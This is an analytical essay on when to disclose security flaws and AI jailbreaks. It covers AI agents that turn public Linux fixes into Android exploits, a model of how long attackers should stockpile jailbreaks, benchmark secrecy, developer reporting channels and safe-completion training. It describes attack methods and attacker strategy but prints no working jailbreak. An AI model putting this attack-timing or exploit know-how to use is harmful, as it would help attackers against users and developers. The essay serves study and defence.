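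*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure with limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but their total volume didn't change. Even at the same volume, earlier attacks can do more harm because they are more likely to hit machines without a patch. The effect was greater in periods with many new vulnerabilities, which suggests that attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. If that still holds, the large number of bugs now being found with AI makes full disclosure riskier.

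Published exploit code may also make attacks easier to notice. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* raises this possibility in its account of a study that found a strong association between the release of exploit code and recorded attacks. Defenders can use the code to write detection rules, which reveal attacks that would otherwise go unrecorded. A rise in recorded attacks after publication therefore somewhat overstates the actual rise in attacks. The same study found that over 80% of exploited flaws had a patch by the time they entered the public catalogue, although attackers can still use a flaw on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch.

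### The gap between a fix and its arrival

The m in the comparison is the time until users are running the repair, which can be much longer than the time needed to write it. Shehada and Qian (2026) studied this gap on Android phones in *Aftershock*. Android is built on the Linux kernel, whose developers fix flaws in public. A fix passes through several versions of the code before phone owners can install it, and meanwhile anyone can read it to see what was wrong.

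Shehada and Qian built a system that automates the attacker's work. It selects public Linux fixes that may matter for Android and, for each one, looks for an Android version that still has the flaw. An AI agent then tries to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app and turn it into an *exploit*, here a program that gives the app complete control of the phone. A separate test runs the finished app on a fresh virtual phone with the normal protections on.

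Of 152 candidate flaws, the system triggered 38 and produced working exploits for 17. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321 in model fees. When adapted to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, the exploits worked in 12 of 14 trials. For the flaws that Google repaired on those phones during the study, the fix arrived a median of 181 days after it had appeared in Linux.

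That median comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone, and an attacker would first have to get a malicious app onto the victim's device. Still, a six-month gap compared with less than a day of work is far outside the range in which publication does more good than harm in the worked comparison. A private report wouldn't have closed this gap, because the public fix itself reveals the flaw.

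More publicity might even have helped, because attackers had the details they needed, while phone makers may not have known which of the many Linux fixes were urgent. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers could use the same kind of system to quickly identify which flaws matter.

Their results show what attackers could do, but real attacks don't seem to have sped up. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in research on software flaws, finds that the time from disclosure to attack hasn't shortened noticeably, judging by the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The catalogue lists a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, so it can miss attacks by careful attackers.

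Repair times haven't changed much either. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. *SoK* sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that, for flaws that vendors fixed, the yearly median wait between report and release ranged from 96 to 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that many vendors take most of the time they have. Google's Chrome team was faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outsiders, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

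A quick repair may also be narrow, fixing the published example but leaving other flaws of the same type. *X.js* (2026) examined security advisories for packages written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Almost half of the 2026 advisories concerned a type of flaw that the same package had already patched, compared with at most 10% in each year through 2024. In AI agents and tools, the median gap between the earlier and later advisories was 11 days. The later flaw could be in different code, so these weren't necessarily failed repairs. AI tools may have found more existing flaws, or AI-written code may have introduced new ones.

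### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

The worked comparison assumes that people who already have an attack are using it. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that they may prefer to wait, because using a jailbreak makes developers more likely to discover and block it, and the same jailbreak could be worth more on a later, more capable model.

The essay models this as a choice of when to use a jailbreak. Let D be the delay in months, h the jailbreak's half-life (the time in which its chance of still working halves) and t the time in which model capability doubles. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the delay is 2^(−D/h). Its value if it works is 1 + D/t, which means that each doubling of capability adds one unit. The expected value of waiting is therefore

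U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t).

At any moment, another month of waiting raises the jailbreak's value at a proportional rate of 1/(t + D) and reduces its chance of working at a rate of ln 2/h. The attacker should wait for as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal when t + D = h/ln 2, so the best delay is

D = h/ln 2 − t,

or zero if that is negative.

The essay sets t to 4.3 months, the research organisation METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working but would be worth about four times as much, so waiting raises its expected value from 1 to 1.9.

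If attackers reason this way, a year without observed attacks is poor evidence that nobody else has the attack, and the harm from leaving the flaw unrepaired grows over time. Twelve months of silence would lead to about 29 units of misuse instead of 12 if u and v in the worked comparison both grew as value does in this model. Publication with a two-month repair would lead to about 27, making it slightly better than silence instead of clearly harmful.

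But this is a stronger reason to tell the developer about the attack than to publish it. A private report that leads to a repair also makes the saved copies useless, without giving the attack to anyone new. Publication helps more than a private report only if it reaches other developers whose models have the same weakness, or leads people to find related attacks.

The model also implies that faster repair could temporarily increase the number of attacks. If the half-life falls below t × ln 2, about three months, attackers gain more by using their jailbreaks immediately than by waiting. The increase would look like a failure of the safeguards, although attackers would be using their jailbreaks on less capable AI systems than they had planned.

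The 13-month figure depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured well. The essay mentions an estimate that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years. A jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for nearly seven years. At the other extreme, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so an attacker might get only a few answers from each jailbreak before it stopped working.

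Evidence about how long jailbreaks last on real models is indirect. Piet and colleagues found that different prompts dominated the votes on JailbreakChat at different times in 2023, but a prompt can lose popularity while it still works. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. This measures how hard it is to find a new jailbreak rather than how long an old one keeps working, which matters more to an attacker who has saved one. Since the old JailbreakChat prompts fared so differently on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the half-life of a jailbreak probably varies a great deal between developers.

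The assumed growth in value matters just as much. If a jailbreak's value doubled every 4.3 months instead of rising by one unit, the attacker in the example would do best to wait forever, which is absurd. If a current AI model can already do what the attacker needs, there is little reason to wait at all. The calculation also omits ordinary impatience, such as a criminal's need for money now. And it assumes that an attacker uses the jailbreak only once, although someone who can use it undetected could profit from it both now and later.

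The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but doesn't identify any. Its argument seems most plausible for a patient intelligence agency with a jailbreak nobody else is likely to find, and least plausible for people trading prompts on a forum.

### What carries over to AI models

The software evidence on rediscovery is probably the part that applies best to attacks on models. Attackers and researchers can run the same automated searches on the same open-weight models and may well find similar attacks, much as Linux researchers now report the same bugs. They are less likely to find exactly the same text, because a jailbreak can be worded in so many ways. Keeping a whole class of attack secret may therefore achieve little once the tools for finding it are common, but keeping an unusually effective prompt secret may still be worthwhile.

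The evidence that software gets safer as people find its flaws applies less well to jailbreaks. A patch usually removes a particular flaw, and a stable program has a limited number of them. Blocking a jailbreak usually leaves the underlying weakness in place, and the developer will soon replace the model with another. Rescorla's pessimistic case, in which finding flaws hardly reduces the number left, is therefore more realistic for jailbreaks than it turned out to be for OpenBSD.

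Unlike Linux developers, the maker of a hosted model can change a private filter without showing anyone the change, so attackers can't learn about the weakness by reading the repair. They can still send test prompts to find out what the filter blocks, but that takes more work than reading a public fix. Private notice is especially attractive for hosted models because the attack can stay private even after the repair.

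Open-weight models are more like Android phones, except that many copies may never get the repair. For those copies m is as long as M, and publishing a working attack can't reduce misuse by speeding up repair. A warning describing the type of attack could still lead businesses running the model to put a filter in front of it.

Nobody has yet counted jailbreak attempts before and after publication, the way Arora and colleagues used honeypots to count attacks on software. AI companies have the records to do this, because they can search old conversations for a jailbreak once they know what it looks like. The number of matches before publication would give an estimate of u, and the increase afterwards would give an estimate of v. The search would miss disguised versions and any use on private copies of open-weight models, but it would still give researchers better grounds for deciding when to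 publish than figures borrowed from software.

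## Full, coordinated and staged disclosure

A researcher who finds an attack on a system in use can publish everything immediately, which security specialists call *full disclosure*. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher first tells the affected developers privately and publishes once they have fixed the problem or an agreed waiting period (an embargo) has ended. *Staged disclosure* means releasing different parts of a finding at different times or to different audiences. *Withholding* means keeping the attack private with no plan to release it, whether or not the researcher announces that it exists.

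A researcher can stage a disclosure by time, audience, level of detail or a combination of these. Skylight Cyber used both time and detail, publishing its reasoning about CylancePROTECT in July 2019 and the working text strings seven weeks later. MLCommons divides its material by audience, letting auditors see records that the public can't.

Staged disclosure became known in AI through OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, which the company called a "staged release". OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February, then the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November. In May it also began sharing the larger versions privately with partners who were preparing for possible misuse by others, so access was staged by audience as well as by date. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported that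 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Staged release suited GPT-2 because the model came in several sizes. OpenAI could release a weak version, watch what people did with it, and still cancel the release of a stronger one. A jailbreak usually has no weaker version to release first, because a text that works is the whole attack. Its discoverer can start by publishing less detail, but how people respond to a description reveals little about how they would misuse the text itself. Staging also becomes pointless once someone else has the same model or attack. Two Brown University students built their own copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version.

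### One jailbreak and four developers

Suppose a researcher attacks developer D's open-weight model and finds a universal jailbreak that also works on the hosted chatbots of companies A, B and C. A can update its filters in 5 days and B in 30. C accepts no reports about jailbreaks and will act only under public pressure. D can train a more resistant version in 60 days, but hundreds of businesses already run copies of the old one, and D doesn't know who they are.

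| Option | A and B | C | Copies of D's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Face a public attack for 5 and 30 days | Hears of the attack and starts a repair | Businesses and attackers learn of it on the same day |
| Coordinated disclosure, 90 days | Finish their repairs before publication | Still vulnerable on day 90 | Many still vulnerable on day 90 |
| Staged disclosure | Finish their repairs before any details come out | Comes under pressure from a public warning on day 30 | Businesses can add filters from day 30, and the working text stays private |
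| Withholding | Vulnerable until they find the attack themselves | The same | The same |

No single embargo suits all four developers. If it ends when A has finished, B's users are exposed to a public attack for another 25 days. A 90-day embargo gives D time to release its new version, but people who already have the attack can keep using it against C, whose customers have had no warning.

On day 90 the researcher has to decide whether to publish even though C hasn't acted. Publishing may push C to act, but until it does, anyone can copy the attack and use it against C. Software researchers often publish at this point anyway, because a company that could extend an embargo forever by not answering would have little reason to answer.

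Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance of a leak is about 8% with four developers. If the researcher also tells 200 businesses that run D's model, it rises to about 98%. Even if the researcher could find all those businesses, warning them privately would be close to publishing the jailbreak.

D's new version may also reveal the attack, because anyone can download both versions and compare their answers. Similarly, an attacker can read public Linux fixes to find flaws in Android phones.

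Staged disclosure serves the businesses better. On day 30 the researcher could publish a warning that names D's model and the class of attack, which may be enough for a business to choose a filter. The researcher could describe the method on day 90 and give the code only to vetted testers. The researcher would never publish the working attack text, because it would still succeed on old copies of D's model. Attackers would also learn from the warning where to search, and they can search on their own copy without anyone noticing. Staging gains time for the old copies but doesn't repair them.

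### What MLCommons published and kept back

Maple and colleagues faced a similar problem with the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which came out in October 2026, because all eight models they tested were open-weight.

Maple and colleagues took all twelve of their attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, tried different settings on about 15 trial requests, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. They later dropped one attack from the results because of a limitation in their automated judge. The harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, came from a public set of about 12,000 practice prompts. They looked for requests that at least two of twelve trial models had answered unsafely but most had handled safely, so that the attacks would have some refusals to overcome.

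Most of the ingredients were therefore already public. The team mainly withheld which attacks it chose, and in which settings and on which requests it used them. Knowing this would save an attacker a good deal of trial and error.

The attacks had the most effect on the types of harmful request that models refused most reliably. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. In the three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters each, the rate rose by about 21 percentage points under attack, but three models are too few to generalize about size.

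| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grades and its change under attack | Everyone |
| Results by type of harm and by class of attack, pooled across models | Everyone |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | Everyone |
| Names of the attacks, altered prompts and code | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| The models and instructions inside the judge | Authorised reviewers |
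| Each model's results by type of harm or class of attack | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |

Maple and colleagues treated publication as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the harm expected in a typical case. For each type of harm, they considered how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether those attackers mainly lacked information or material resources. Instructions add little for an attacker who lacks only materials. Indiscriminate weapons fared badly on these criteria because their worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and attackers mainly lack specialised knowledge.

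A worst-case test could easily forbid publishing anything, since almost any result could contribute to some conceivable harm. Maple and colleagues use the word "realistically" to prevent that, but they set no explicit threshold for it. In practice they also weighed benefits. Material about child sexual exploitation has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Maple and colleagues expect to publish those results in future releases.

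The team held the results back this time because the numbers weren't accurate enough. A member organisation of MLCommons had proposed publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and the team adopted the rule. The team's judge gives only a yes or no, so any margin of error would have accounted for the choice of requests but not for the judge's own mistakes.

The samples were also small. The 3.65% for plain requests about weapons is 7 unsafe answers out of 192 across all eight models. Each model received only 24 of those requests, so one answer changes its rate by about 4 points. A model that answered all 24 safely could still have a true unsafe rate of almost 12%, at 95% confidence. The attacked versions produced more answers, but they reused the same 24 requests.

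Developers had 14 days' notice. That would be long enough for A in the example to adjust its filters, but it couldn't protect copies of these eight models that other people were already running.

Keeping attacks secret can hide a study's mistakes from readers. Maple and colleagues had meant to exclude any model that had helped to generate the attack prompts. After the tests, they discovered that one attack had used a small Qwen model that was also among the eight under test, which may have made that model look weaker than it was. They calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. Because the names of the attacks are secret, readers wouldn't know about the overlap if the team hadn't reported it.

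### The case for open test material

JailbreakBench, a benchmark that academic researchers introduced in 2024, requires anyone who submits an attack to release the prompts with it. Its creators argue that other researchers can't reproduce a result without the prompts.

The MLCommons work gives this argument some support. Maple and colleagues sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the papers that had introduced their attacks. They suggest that those papers counted success differently, that newer models may be harder to attack, and that attacks made for one model don't always transfer well to others. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the original prompts and the models' replies. If the papers had included them, anyone could rescore the replies and see how much of the difference came from the definition of success.

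The main objection is that developers can train on public test items, or train a model to give answers that a public judge passes. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, an assessment in which most public benchmarks scored near zero for longevity.

How much it matters that developers can train on published prompts depends on what people use the results for. A paper showing that a particular model failed in 2025 stays correct even if developers later train on its prompts, but a benchmark that helps buyers choose between next year's models loses much of its value once developers have trained on the test. JailbreakBench's rule therefore suits research papers better than public rankings, and MLCommons has a better scientific reason for secrecy than researchers publishing a single attack usually do.

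Other benchmarks have tried compromises. JBDistill regenerates its prompts so that developers can't prepare for them, and SORRY-Bench restricts access to its data and issues new versions. A benchmark could also publish each set of prompts after replacing it. Outsiders could then check old results, but the prompts might still work on old copies of open-weight models.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

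Coordinated disclosure requires someone at the developer to receive the report. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

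Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be admitted to the programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's grading against a rubric they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness. In the example with four developers, reporting to A could prevent the researcher from telling B.

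Anthropic has much looser terms for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. It set up a channel for these reports after the US government cut off access to the model in June. Anyone can send a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, but the subject matter may also play a part. Working instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them, whereas many software flaws lose their value to attackers once patched. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but not permanently concealing that the jailbreak existed or how long the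 company took to fix it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it asks people to report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these reporting tools and found no way to describe a method and no promise of a response. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

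Google is right that a single report rarely leads to a complete repair. For example, filters stopped the old JailbreakChat prompts but not automated searches. But this is a poor reason to refuse a report, because a filter that blocks the reported text within days still protects users from everyone who has copied it.

SpaceXAI tells researchers to report model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may fear creating records that could support negligence lawsuits against them. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive since 2024, but nobody has shown that it explains why SpaceXAI or any other developer failed to respond to a report.

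The rules of existing reporting channels vary widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's bug bounty form had 7 fields, while the form for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Organisations that receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, but only Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) asked this on their forms.

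The nine systems that allow public disclosure include forms from OpenAI and Anthropic. These forms probably belong to the companies' general security programmes, which have different terms from the weapons bounties, so they probably don't contradict the complaint about confidentiality.

Longpre and colleagues also built a tool, FLARE-AI, that lets a researcher report a flaw to many recipients with one form. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. The tool then generates a standard report that other organisations' software can process. The researcher can download the report or have the tool send it to selected developers, databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC. The tool keeps no copy by default. Its usefulness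 depends on partner organisations keeping their commitments to connect to it, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also considered how to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. In 2025 they welcomed public programmes for reporting ways to bypass them, but warned that developers would first need sound basic security and enough staff to sort the reports.

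### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements immediately. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Each developer would publish its grading rubric, accept reports all year and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

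A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at once under a limited embargo. Participating developers would fund the rewards. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help researchers publish with credit and release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

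This would solve several of the problems in the four-developer example. A and B would learn of the attack at the same time, and the published figures would put pressure on C without revealing it. The clearinghouse could also share examples for training filters. But it couldn't repair the copies of D's model, and it would do little about a developer that refused to take part and didn't mind a bad score.

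A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI largely avoids this risk by storing nothing, but it can't grade reports or manage an embargo. Money is another difficulty, because developers would pay rewards through the organisation that grades their failures. Gleave also has an interest in the outcome, because FAR.AI does the kind of testing that a clearinghouse would need. But under the present arrangement, developers grade their own failures, and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much those members use it.

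### Announcing a weakness without the method

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies had told the US government about them and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers.

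The companies did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings weaken the affected systems or break them completely.

In the week before the statement, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against post-quantum cryptography. Two days later, on December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, without making clear whether it meant that research. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it did not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as calling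 the discovery "new" and "valid". People speculated online that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Two rival companies and two governments would be unlikely to all vouch for a discovery that didn't exist. But the governments' confirmations aren't independent, because Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The companies also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses.

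The severity is even harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report on what AI companies had told the agency. That account is consistent with there being no immediate threat, but it sounds far more alarming.

The companies could prove a complete break without revealing the method by recovering the secret part of a key that someone else generated. This would still reveal which algorithm was weak. An attack that reduces the necessary computation but still leaves an impossible amount is harder to demonstrate, because nobody can run it to the end. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) draws this distinction between two of Anthropic's earlier attacks. Anyone can run the attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and see it recover keys for a weaker version. The attack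 on a simplified form of AES, a very common cipher, is a subtler speedup. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described both of those attacks openly in July. Neither affected a system in production, so secrecy had little benefit. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

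Google researchers found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things. In March 2026 they published estimates of the computing resources the attack would need in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), but withheld the *circuits*, the sequences of quantum operations that carry it out. They tried to prove their result mathematically while keeping the circuits secret. They reasoned that because vulnerabilities of this kind are hard to fix, ordinary coordinated disclosure didn't require them to release the means of attack.

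They supported the estimates with a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit of the stated size. A program checked that the secret circuit performed the central calculation correctly on 9,000 random inputs.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security company exploited bugs in the checking program to forge a proof of a better result. According to Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the flawed system could even certify a circuit with no Toffoli gates, a type of logical operation the attack requires. Google repaired the program and its scientific claims survived, but before the repair, readers couldn't have told a true claim from a forged one by checking the proof.

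The method didn't stay secret either. PostQuantum, a website about quantum security, reports that another researcher, Schrottenloher, reconstructed it. The site also summarises objections from the quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney, who argues that announcing a secret solution attracted far more scrutiny than publishing it would have, and that knowing a problem has a solution can remove the hardest part of solving it. He mentions the mathematician George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems because he mistook them for homework. Gidney adds that the announcement showed anyone who wanted the details whom to pressure for them.

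Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less than Google did. Google had named its target and the size of its solution, so rivals could tell when they had matched it. Rivals who read the December statement learn that AI models can find weaknesses of this kind, that the weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than the programming, and that the post-quantum standards don't have them. Withholding the dates probably also makes it harder to work out which generation of models found the weaknesses, and how quickly.

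The best argument for announcing the findings is that people can act on the warning without knowing the method. They can move to post-quantum cryptography, which many organisations were already planning to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move from several years away to the first half of 2027. But without the method, an organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know which of its systems are weakest. New cryptography also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and may be able to read later.

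Independent cryptographers could check the findings in confidence. Late in November several prominent ones, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a break. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the group promised a statement on its website but identified no broken system. A member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, was warning people at the time not to believe unverified claims that AI could suddenly break encryption. Governments confirmed a real discovery within days, so even leading specialists had little evidence for judging the rumours.

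The companies themselves argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, secrecy will protect people only until someone else finds the same weaknesses, so the move to new cryptography must finish before then. The companies have given no date or condition for naming the affected algorithms.

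## Refusal and partial help when an AI assistant is asked for an attack

A researcher who has found an attack usually decides once whether to publish it, while the developer of an AI assistant that can write attacks has to settle the same question for every request. Each answer reaches only one person, but the assistant may give similar answers to thousands of people and can tailor the attack to the target each person names. The assistant also can't confirm who is asking, and an honest tester and a criminal may want the same thing because a working demonstration is hard to separate from an attack.

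Unlike a publisher, the developer can change the assistant's future answers, keep records of requests, and ban people who misuse the service. But it can't take back an attack that a user has already copied.

These decisions matter more as models get better at writing attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 51 defences from real research code and asked them to write programs that would produce adversarial images. A defence counted as broken if the images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its usual level. The best agent on this set, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of another 24 defences, which were simplified versions written as teaching exercises. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent never got the code running in a usable form for 20 of the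 40 real defences it failed to break, so it never reached the attack in those cases.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents built on models from three developers wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones on open-weight models. The agents mostly recombined ideas from a library of earlier attacks, so published attacks can help AI agents as well as human readers.

### From an explanation to a working attack

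*Full help* gives the user everything they asked for, including a working attack if they asked for one. *Refusal* gives them none of it. *Partial help* serves the legitimate part of the request and leaves out the part that would work as an attack.

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image filter to block photographs of guns for sale, and someone asks an assistant for a gun photograph that the filter will accept. The user may be an engineer at the marketplace, an outside researcher or a gun seller. The assistant could stop at any of these levels:

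| Level of help | What an honest tester loses if the assistant refuses | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what adversarial examples are | A convenient explanation | Almost nothing, since textbooks cover it |
| Demonstrate one on a toy classifier of handwritten digits | A few hours of work, or a way to learn | A little practice |
| Test a model on the user's own computer | The main way to measure a defence before release | A tool that may also work on similar systems |
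| Describe the classes of weakness the marketplace's filter probably has | A checklist for tests and repairs | A short list of approaches to try first |
| Supply a photograph that the live filter accepts | Direct proof that the system in use fails | The attack itself |

The first two levels are easy to allow, because refusing them mostly wastes students' time. The last level is fairly easy to refuse, because the marketplace's own engineer can ask for help testing the company's copy of the filter instead, while the gun seller has no copy to test. Refusal hurts an outside researcher more, because only a test of the live system would prove that the system fails.

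Requests to test the user's own model are harder to judge. Attacks often transfer between similar systems, so code that defeats the user's model may also defeat the marketplace's. If the marketplace uses an open-weight model, the user's copy may be identical to it. Working code for a private test can therefore help an attacker more than a description of the live filter's weaknesses, although the description names a real target.

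The details of a request to get altered photographs past an image filter give some evidence about its purpose. An engineer testing the filter usually wants to know how often it fails across thousands of photographs and how to retrain it, while a seller trying to evade it needs only one photograph that passes. An assistant could write a test that measures the failure rate and adds the altered photographs to the filter's training data. This would help the engineer more than a single successful photograph, but a capable attacker could still extract the attack from the code.

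Sensible partial help might include the explanation, the toy demonstration, a plan for testing the filter with the marketplace's permission, and advice on reporting a failure. The engineer can continue from there, and the seller learns little that wasn't already public. Partial help is harder to give when someone requests a universal jailbreak, because text found by testing an open-weight model at home may also work on a hosted chatbot.

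### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company changed this for GPT-5. The paper compares two questions that ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks electrically. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question sounded innocent, but it referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

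*Safe-completion training* produces this behaviour in two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives a score for each. One grading model scores how well the answer complies with the safety policy (s), and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

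r = h × s.

In the marketplace example, a photograph that defeats the filter might be fully helpful (h = 1) but a clear violation (s = 0), so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation with a plan for an authorised test might score s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. If training added the scores instead of multiplying them, the reward for the working attack would be 1, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

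Even with multiplication, training can favour an answer that slightly oversteps the policy if it is helpful enough. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 would score 0.72, more than the fully compliant plan.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The test is now whether an answer would give "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all count. For example, a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable, but targeted instructions are not. The model is still supposed to refuse even general information to someone who has clearly stated a harmful intent.

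Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. These models differ in many ways, so the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful when its answers were safe. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

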